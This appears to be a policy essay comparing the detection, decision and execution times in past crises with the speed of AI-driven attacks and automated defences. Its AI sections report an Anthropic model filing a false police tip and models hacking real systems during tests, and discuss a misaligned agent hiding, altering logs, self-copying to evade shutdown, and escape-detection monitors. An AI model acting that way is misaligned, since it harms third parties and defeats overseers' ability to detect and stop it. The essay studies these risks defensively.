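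The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the official response in *Bank Regulation* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits only up to $250,000, and by law it normally had to handle a failed bank in the cheapest way. It could guarantee larger deposits only if the FDIC and the Federal Reserve both recommended an exception and the Treasury secretary approved it. Senior officials began discussing the wider danger on the evening of 9 March, and staff started drafting the recommendation on 11 March. The secretary signed at 5:56 p.m. on Sunday 12 March. The agencies announced the guarantee 19 minutes later, and customers had their money on Monday morning.

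Congress had created the exception in 1991, so it didn't have to pass a law that weekend. Planning helped much less. In December 2022, SVB had submitted its first plan for handling its own failure, but the plan didn't name potential buyers and the FDIC had not finished reviewing it. When the FDIC tried to sell the bank over the weekend, it received only one valid bid, which was too expensive to accept.

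The weekend also helped officials. Because banks were closed, they had something like a two-day trading halt, with Monday's opening as a deadline. If the run had begun on a Monday, they would have had to decide while depositors were still withdrawing money from other banks.

The government was too late to save Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed within two days of its announcement, but it kept the panic from bringing down many more banks. The FDIC estimated that the failures of SVB and Signature Bank would cost its insurance fund $22.5 billion.

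Supervisors had been much slower before the run. The Federal Reserve downgraded SVB in June 2022 and began preparing an enforcement action that August, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

### A quick withdrawal and a slow recovery

On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a routine update with a fault that made computers crash, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but by then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

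Recovery took about 200 times as long as the withdrawal. Many systems were working again within hours, but the share of the affected type of installation back online did not reach about 99% until the evening of 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The company could send a corrected file over the internet, but some computers crashed before they could receive it. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* directed the owners of those computers to a manual workaround, which staff often had to carry out one machine at a time.

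No government could have withdrawn the update faster, because only CrowdStrike controlled it. The failure was also obvious, since computers crashed within minutes of receiving the update.

### Fourteen months inside SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes software that companies and agencies use to manage their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company and put test code into its main product in September 2019, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). In February 2020 the spies added a hidden backdoor, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to nearly 18,000 customers in ordinary updates. The spies broke into a much smaller number of valuable targets, including federal agencies.

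The security company FireEye detected the intrusion in November 2020, after finding the spies in its own network. That was 14 months after the test code, or 22 months after January 2019, the earliest date SolarWinds' chief executive gave for the breach. The government moved quickly once it heard the news. SolarWinds learned of the backdoor on 12 December, and the next day the federal cybersecurity agency ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software.

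Disconnecting the software did not remove intruders who had already moved elsewhere in the network. Some agencies were still working on their response 13 months later, when GAO reviewed it in *Cybersecurity* (2022). Officials told GAO that sharing information between agencies had often been slow and difficult, and that some agencies had not kept the records investigators needed. Agencies also disagreed on how serious the intrusion was. According to SC Magazine, 19 agencies did not report it as a "major incident", and 16 of them gave no explanation.

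### The first three months of Covid-19

The first known Covid-19 patients in Wuhan fell ill in early December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak on 31 December. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee had failed to agree on whether to do so. The United States restricted travel from China on 31 January but did not declare a national emergency until 13 March, 73 days after the WHO learned of the outbreak.

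The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19 for the WHO, called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments had been warned by then but were waiting to see what would happen.

Waiting is especially harmful when a threat grows exponentially. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by five. Britain's Covid inquiry reported in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier might have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

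South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first Covid-19 cases around 20 January 2020, but South Korea made tests widely available much sooner. Its health officials had held a rehearsal in December for an outbreak of an unknown coronavirus. Its parliament had given regulators the power to approve tests quickly after an earlier epidemic, and the regulators approved the first commercial kit on 4 February. American officials sent out a test with a faulty component that month and did not let qualified laboratories use their own tests until 29 February.

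### Which part took longest

The table measures decision time from detection to the main order, and execution from that order until most of the work was complete.

| Crisis | Detection | Decision | Execution | Longest part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVB bank run | Less than a day | About 3 days | Overnight | Decision |
| CrowdStrike update | Under 78 minutes | Under 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days | Execution |
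| SolarWinds intrusion | 14 to 22 months | 2 to 6 weeks | At least 13 months | Detection |
| Covid-19 in the US, to March 2020 | About 4 weeks | 73 days | Unfinished | Decision |

The slowest stage of a response varies from crisis to crisis. Detection took longest when the opponent was hiding, and decision took longest when the danger was visible but the remedy was expensive. Execution was slow when people had to make repairs by hand. A government that used AI only to speed up its decisions would have gained several weeks in the pandemic but almost no time against the SolarWinds spies.

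The faster steps were taken by people who already had the power to act. For SVB, the law specified which officials had to agree. CrowdStrike had a clear signal and sole control of its update. South Korea had legal authority and a rehearsed plan for testing. In South Korea's 2024 martial law crisis, the constitution specified exactly which vote by lawmakers would end it. Four crises are too few to show how much each factor contributes. The comparison is also limited because stopping a virus is harder than guaranteeing deposits, which the Treasury secretary could do with a signature.

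An attacker who needs 48 hours at human speed would have finished before all of these responses except the withdrawal of the CrowdStrike update. Extra speed adds little against institutions this slow, or against companies that take weeks to notice an intruder. But governments respond faster to open violence than to an ambiguous warning, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly they would respond to an attack that begins with explosions.

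### How long AI incidents go unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (102.5 The Bone, 2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

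Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had held the tip in their records the whole time, but their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter prevented any harm, even though nobody knew that an AI had written the message.

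In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic said that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. But some incidents that were more serious also went unnoticed for months. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The earliest incident found in that review dated from April.

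That review covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) but missed some tests that had internet access. In August the company found another break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other cases as serious.

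In these incidents, the decision to stop took hours, but detection took months. The records existed, but nobody had looked at them for this purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since deployed a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. The program blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When it works, all three parts of the response are over before the action takes effect. It can stop only actions it detects, and only on systems where Anthropic has installed it.

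None of these models tried to stay hidden for months. A misaligned agent that did might be harder to find, particularly if it could alter the transcripts.

### Reporting deadlines

Three jurisdictions have set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents.

| Jurisdiction | Deadline | Starts when the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the incident |
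| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred |
| European Union | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Learns that its model was involved |

The European deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that most leading developers have signed. The underlying law, the AI Act, requires only that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents without undue delay.

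California's law covers events such as injuries caused by a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Philadelphia tip was probably too minor to count, but if it had, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline and missed New York's 72-hour one. Neither rule would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found out, because both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident.

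Even if a developer noticed a 48-hour attack immediately, the attack would end before New York's deadline for reporting it. Reporting rules are more useful against slow preparation. An official who reads several companies' reports can connect incidents that each company saw separately, but may lack the power to act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, receives the reports but cannot order a developer to switch off a model.

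### Preparing for a loss of control

In 2025, Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe studied emergency preparedness for a loss of control of AI. They divided the response into detecting the incident, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it, and drew lessons from other high-risk industries. They found that developers and governments had no common definition of a loss of control. Without one, a company's engineers may spend hours arguing about whether an event is serious enough to report. An agreed list of warning signs, each with a named person to call, would speed up both detection and decisions.

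Another RAND team ran exercises in which participants played senior American officials during an attack by AI agents. The responses players favored depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Officials might threaten a foreign government with retaliation or arrest a criminal gang, but neither response works on an AI acting for itself. An attacker could gain time just by making the evidence point to another country.

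Governments can reduce that risk by talking to each other. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. An earlier example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. A direct line removes the delay in sending a message, but the recipients still have to decide whether to believe it.

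### Shutting down AI systems

To shut down a misaligned agent, officials would have to find out where it is running, reach the people who control those computers and get them to act. They would then have to keep it from starting again elsewhere. The difficulty depends mostly on where the agent's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are stored.

If the model's weights exist only on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the model without anyone's permission, possibly within minutes. Customers would lose the service, and a hospital or power company that relied on it might suffer harm. If the model also runs on rented servers, the cloud companies have to help shut it down. If the agent has copied itself to stolen or privately owned computers, nobody has a list of the machines to shut down.

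Governments have less direct control. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model. American officials would probably have to use powers written for other purposes. The Communications Act, for instance, lets the president close communications facilities when war threatens, but it is unclear whether this power covers AI data centres. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required large developers to be able to shut down the models they control, but the governor vetoed it.

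RAND's Michael Vermeer examined three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing specialized AI programs to hunt it down. None would work reliably, and the first two would do enormous harm to people.

No published test has measured how long a large AI shutdown would take, so estimates rely on other emergencies. In January 2011 Egypt's government had the main internet providers cut nearly all of the country's connections within about half an hour. A few companies controlled most of the connections, and the government had power over all of them. A worldwide shutdown would need thousands of network operators under many governments to cooperate.

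On 11 September 2001, 59 minutes after the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center, American air traffic managers ordered every aircraft over the country to land. Nobody had ever given such an order. Controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft and cleared the sky of civilian traffic in about two and a half hours. This is good evidence that a shutdown can be very fast, even without a rehearsal, when the signal is clear and someone is clearly responsible for acting on it. But the last hijacked plane crashed 18 minutes after the order, so the attack ended long before the shutdown was complete. The other pilots also obeyed the order, which hostile AI agents would not do.

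An incomplete shutdown may only give defenders more time. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are running and a shutdown stops 99% of them. If the remaining 100 can double their number every day, there will be 10,000 again in about six and a half days. That is enough time to search for the surviving copies if investigators already know how to recognize them.

Officials will also hesitate because a false alarm would be expensive. Wohlstetter's advice to prepare a range of responses applies here. A developer could first cut an agent's internet access, then pause the model, and turn off the whole data centre only if those measures failed. The first step costs so little that the engineer on duty could be allowed to take it without asking anyone.

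### What happens once governments mobilize

A more optimistic view of the human side is also possible, because governments that start slowly can later bring in resources that few opponents can match. In February 2020 the US Treasury's emergency fund for financial crises held $94 billion. By the end of March, Congress had added at least $454 billion, according to GAO, as part of a relief law worth about $2 trillion. After Pearl Harbor, American factories went on to build about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, while Japan built 28,000.

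On this view, a fast attacker has to win before the government has mobilized. Suppose the attacker gains one unit of territory, money or computing power a day and needs 50 to reach the point of no return. The government does nothing for 30 days, then takes back five units a day. The attacker's gains peak at 30 units and are gone about a week later. To win, the attacker would have to gain at least 1.7 units a day. Even a modest increase in speed could therefore change the result, but only if the attacker gains units faster and doesn't just plan faster.

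Mobilization also has limits. By the time Congress passed its relief law, the virus had spread throughout the country, and money could not bring it back under control. Mobilization also depends on working payment systems, communications and factories, and on officials who agree about whom they are fighting. If an attacker took control of these systems first, or kept the government from working out who was responsible, the government might never be able to use its larger resources.

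## Do AI-equipped defenders cancel the advantage?

A government can recover from a slow start if the fight lasts for months, but an intruder in a computer network may need only minutes to succeed. Many companies therefore use AI systems to detect and respond to attacks. Defensive systems as fast as the attacker's can cancel the attacker's advantage only if they don't have to wait for people.

### When both sides speed up equally

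Suppose an attack takes 29 minutes, the average breakout time CrowdStrike reported for 2025, and the defender's software needs one minute to detect the intruder and disconnect the computer. One company lets the software act immediately. Another requires a person's approval first, which takes 15 minutes, so its response takes 16 minutes. Both companies stop an attacker working at human speed. If the attacker becomes ten times as fast, the attack takes 2.9 minutes, and only the first company stops it in time.

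Faster machines barely help the second company. In this table, both sides speed up by the same factor.

| Speed of both sides' machines | Attack | Automatic response | Response that waits for approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 29 min | 1 min | 16 min |
| 2× | 14.5 min | 30 s | 15.5 min |
| 10× | 2.9 min | 6 s | 15.1 min |
| 100× | 17 s | 0.6 s | 15 min |

If *A* is the attack time at the original speed, *M* the time the defender's machines need and *H* the wait for a person, then machines that are *s* times as fast on both sides give an attack time of *A*/*s* and a response time of *M*/*s* + *H*. The defender wins only if

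s < (A − M) / H

which is 28/15, or about 1.9, in the example. Without the wait for approval there is no such limit, and the automatic response takes a twenty-ninth of the attack time at any speed.

Attackers sometimes have to wait for people too. If the intruder in the example did something the defender could detect and then also had to wait 20 minutes for an employee to open a message, the defender would have time for a 15-minute approval, no matter how fast both sides' machines became.

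### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can avoid the race if they remove the flaw before anyone attacks. Buterin expects developers with strong AI to do this before they release their software. The Pentagon's research agency tested part of the idea in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, explains that the teams had to build fully autonomous systems to find and repair flaws in real C and Java projects.

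DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of the competition's final. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in software with 54 million lines of code. The seven teams' systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

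DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of any successful task, which might only be proving that a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, though some of the money went on real flaws and on several teams solving the same problem. The success rates also combine seven systems, so a company with only one of them would have found fewer flaws.

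The systems proved useful outside the contest. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

General-purpose models have since found far more. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations in June. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to help find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with another Claude model.

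Early access gave these defenders a head start. It doesn't last, because Anthropic expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon.

### The wait for a fix

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some of them unchecked, to 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some reports may be false alarms and Anthropic may miss patches that developers release quietly. The maintainers of these projects are often volunteers, and they took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. In May, some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

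Companies repaired their own code faster, using another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and didn't have to persuade an outside project to accept each change.

The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the growing number of reported software flaws and the stagnant capacity to repair them to an economy in which prices rise but output doesn't. Some programmes that accept such reports have closed because of the backlog, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

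A patch doesn't protect an organization until it is installed. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 report found that the median time to fully patch flaws that attackers were already known to exploit had risen from 32 days to 43. More than 13,000 organizations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before.

Suppose a project takes 14 days to write a patch and its users take another 43 days to install it. An AI that wrote the patch in 45 minutes would be almost 450 times as fast as the project, but it would shorten the 57-day total by only about a quarter. Attackers don't wait that long. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker that puts the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack at less than a day in 2026, down from about a year in 2021.

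Companies have good reasons to delay some updates. A company that tests each update first is less likely to suffer a failure like the one caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024. AI can speed up the testing, but a hospital may still have to wait until it can take a scanner out of service. Meanwhile, attackers can use the same kind of AI to find flaws that defenders have not yet fixed.

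### Containing an intruder automatically

When prevention fails, software can still cut off the intruder without waiting for a person. In a case Microsoft published in August 2026, a user at the sales company QNET opened a malicious file, and Microsoft's Defender software isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first alert. The software spent 102 seconds comparing alerts and choosing a response, and 26 seconds carrying it out. It blocked all the computer's connections except those Defender needed, and Microsoft observed no further malicious activity.

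That response would beat the tenfold-faster attack in the example, which takes 174 seconds, but not the 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike recorded in 2025. In Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first alert came at 09:23, so the intruder may have had almost an hour before the 128 seconds began.

Microsoft says Defender isolates a computer only when it is confident enough to be right 99% of the time, so about one in 100 isolations would be a mistake. That figure doesn't cover attacks the software misses, and a stricter threshold usually means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. The case also comes from Microsoft, which sells the software, so it is evidence of what automatic containment can do but not of how well it usually works.

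Two other Microsoft cases show that a two-minute response helps little if the software starts it a day late or after an irreversible theft. In one (Microsoft, 2026), Defender raised alerts on the first day, while the intruder was exploring the network. It restricted five accounts only on the second day, after the intruder had gained control of several powerful ones, and then blocked thousands of login attempts. In the other, the intruder's first malicious action had already exposed the whole network's credentials, and Microsoft concluded that it could no longer block the route to full control.

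### What delegation cost in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify and attack incoming missiles largely automatically. American Patriot batteries fired at eleven targets during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory. Nine of the targets were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, whose three crew members were killed.

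The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the first mistake happened. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the software's broad description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's identification signal, probably because the system that identified it as friendly had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the air traffic around them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

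The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot missile defence system a substantial success because no Iraqi missile aimed at a defended area caused damage or deaths. But it found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, not a war with 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and only nine missiles to intercept. It recommended giving operators more control and improving identification and communications.

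An error that seems rare can still be unacceptable when there are few real targets. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the American engagements. Automatic defences on a computer network face a similar problem, since nearly everything they examine is harmless.

Hawley traces the accidents to what he calls "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, without checking whether they could do it. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misidentified aircraft, but the operators' training did not include this information. The crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. When the Army investigated, it called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

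The crew formally controlled the decision to fire at the Tornado, but they had neither the time nor the information to judge whether the software was right. According to the essay in The Cipher Brief, this kind of review is the worst of both options, because it slows the machine without making it safer. The essay cites reports that Israeli officers in Gaza were under too much pressure to properly check the targets they approved from an AI system called Lavender.

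The same thing can happen in a company's security team. If its software sends 60 approval requests an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, the company needs five people checking requests full time. A single person would have only a minute for each request and would probably start to approve everything.

### Delegating only part of the decision

A defender doesn't have to choose between approving every action and approving none. It can authorize particular actions in advance, let machines take the reversible ones immediately, and delay those that nobody can undo. A company might divide them up like this:

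| Action | Who decides | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnect one laptop | Software, immediately | Reconnect it within minutes |
| Lock an administrator's account | Software, for an hour unless a person extends it | Unlock it |
| Disconnect a factory | The engineer on duty | Restart it, but lose a day's production |
| Delete all backups | Two managers, after a two-hour wait | Impossible |

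When managers approve automatic responses in advance, they can take weeks to decide which computers the software may disconnect and how much certainty to require. Defender works partly in this way. Its isolation of a computer ends automatically after a set time, and staff can end it sooner. Microsoft also lets customers exempt particular accounts and devices from automatic action, though it advises against this because exemptions weaken the protection.

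Defenders can limit the cost of false alarms by starting with reversible actions. Suppose waiting for a person would let the attack succeed, and disconnecting a laptop prevents $50,000 of damage if the alarm is real but costs $500 if it is false. Acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the damage prevented and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. This threshold is about 1% for the laptop. It rises to 50% for stopping a factory if that would prevent $1 million of damage in a real attack but cost $1 million in a false alarm. A person can do the 15-minute review after the laptop is offline, when the delay no longer helps the attacker.

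Defenders also need to limit the total number of actions their software can take without approval, because many small reversible actions can add up to a large loss, as Knight Capital's small trades did. A company could let its software disconnect up to 20 computers an hour and require approval for more. But a fast worm might reach the 21st computer before anyone approved disconnecting it, so the company would have to weigh that risk against the risk of disconnecting too many computers.

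Defenders can slow an attack by deliberately delaying a step it depends on. Suppose the tenfold-faster attack must delete a company's backups to reach its point of no return, and a separate system holds every deletion for two hours. The attack now takes at least two hours, however fast the intruder works. The company that needs 15 minutes for approval can easily respond in time, provided the first deletion request raises an alarm and the intruder can't bypass the delay. The company's own deletions also take two hours, but it rarely needs to delete backups in a hurry.

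Banks can use the same approach with payments, provided they have a moment to check a transfer before the money leaves. One bank in Anthropic's programme used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

Delaying isn't suitable for every irreversible action. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, but if a real missile had been flying towards the battery, waiting could have killed the soldiers. In such cases the defender can only improve the decision beforehand, for example with better identification equipment, a narrower description of the threat or more realistic training.

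### Advantages on each side

Defenders own the systems that attackers want to control, so they can disconnect, wipe and rebuild computers, and read records that an intruder has never seen. They can also rehearse their response and repair flaws before an attack. They usually have more computing power too. A large company can run AI agents in its own data centres, while an agent that has escaped from its developer has to steal or rent computers without attracting attention. More computing power lets the defender watch more machines at once, but it doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for a person to act.

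Attackers can choose to start when defenders are slow to respond. If an approval takes 15 minutes on a Tuesday morning but two hours on a Sunday night, the 29-minute attack succeeds on Sunday night even at human speed. The defender can pay for someone to be on duty at all hours or delegate more decisions to machines at night.

Attackers can also accept more errors than defenders. A criminal who accidentally crashes a hospital's computer loses one target, but a defender who does the same may harm patients. The criminal can therefore give an AI agent full control sooner than the hospital can. Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If a defender has a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

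A misaligned agent can't afford as many failures as a criminal if its developer would shut it down after one exposed attempt.

All these defences fail if the defending systems share the attacker's goals or the attacker subverts them. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, has warned that attackers could exploit automatic containment, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

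### Statements on human control in 2026

Technology companies mostly promised in 2026 that people would keep control, but they meant different things by it. OpenAI's engineers decide whether to deploy a fix that its model has helped prepare, before it takes effect. Microsoft tells customers that they keep full control because their staff can undo every automatic action. Letting the system act first is much faster, but it works only for actions that staff really can undo.

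The essay in The Cipher Brief argues against a single rule for all decisions. It recommends separating reversible actions from irreversible ones, and either giving reviewers enough time to do their job or admitting that the machine decides. It treats automatic action as more acceptable on computer networks than in lethal strikes, because mistakes on networks put fewer lives directly at risk.

Governments focused on weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's stated position was broader. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation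 as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi had taken the same position at talks in Washington in September (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

The September talks produced more specific plans. Besides the channel for AI incidents, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Such contacts could help people interrupt the kind of spiral between automated systems that Scharre fears, if the systems act slowly enough for people to talk.

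Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the November agreement as covering major military decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Requiring a person to approve every shot would prevent ships from using their automatic defences against incoming missiles, while only requiring people to write the rules in advance would let machines do everything else. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have met either requirement, so a useful agreement would also have to specify how much time and information the person needs.
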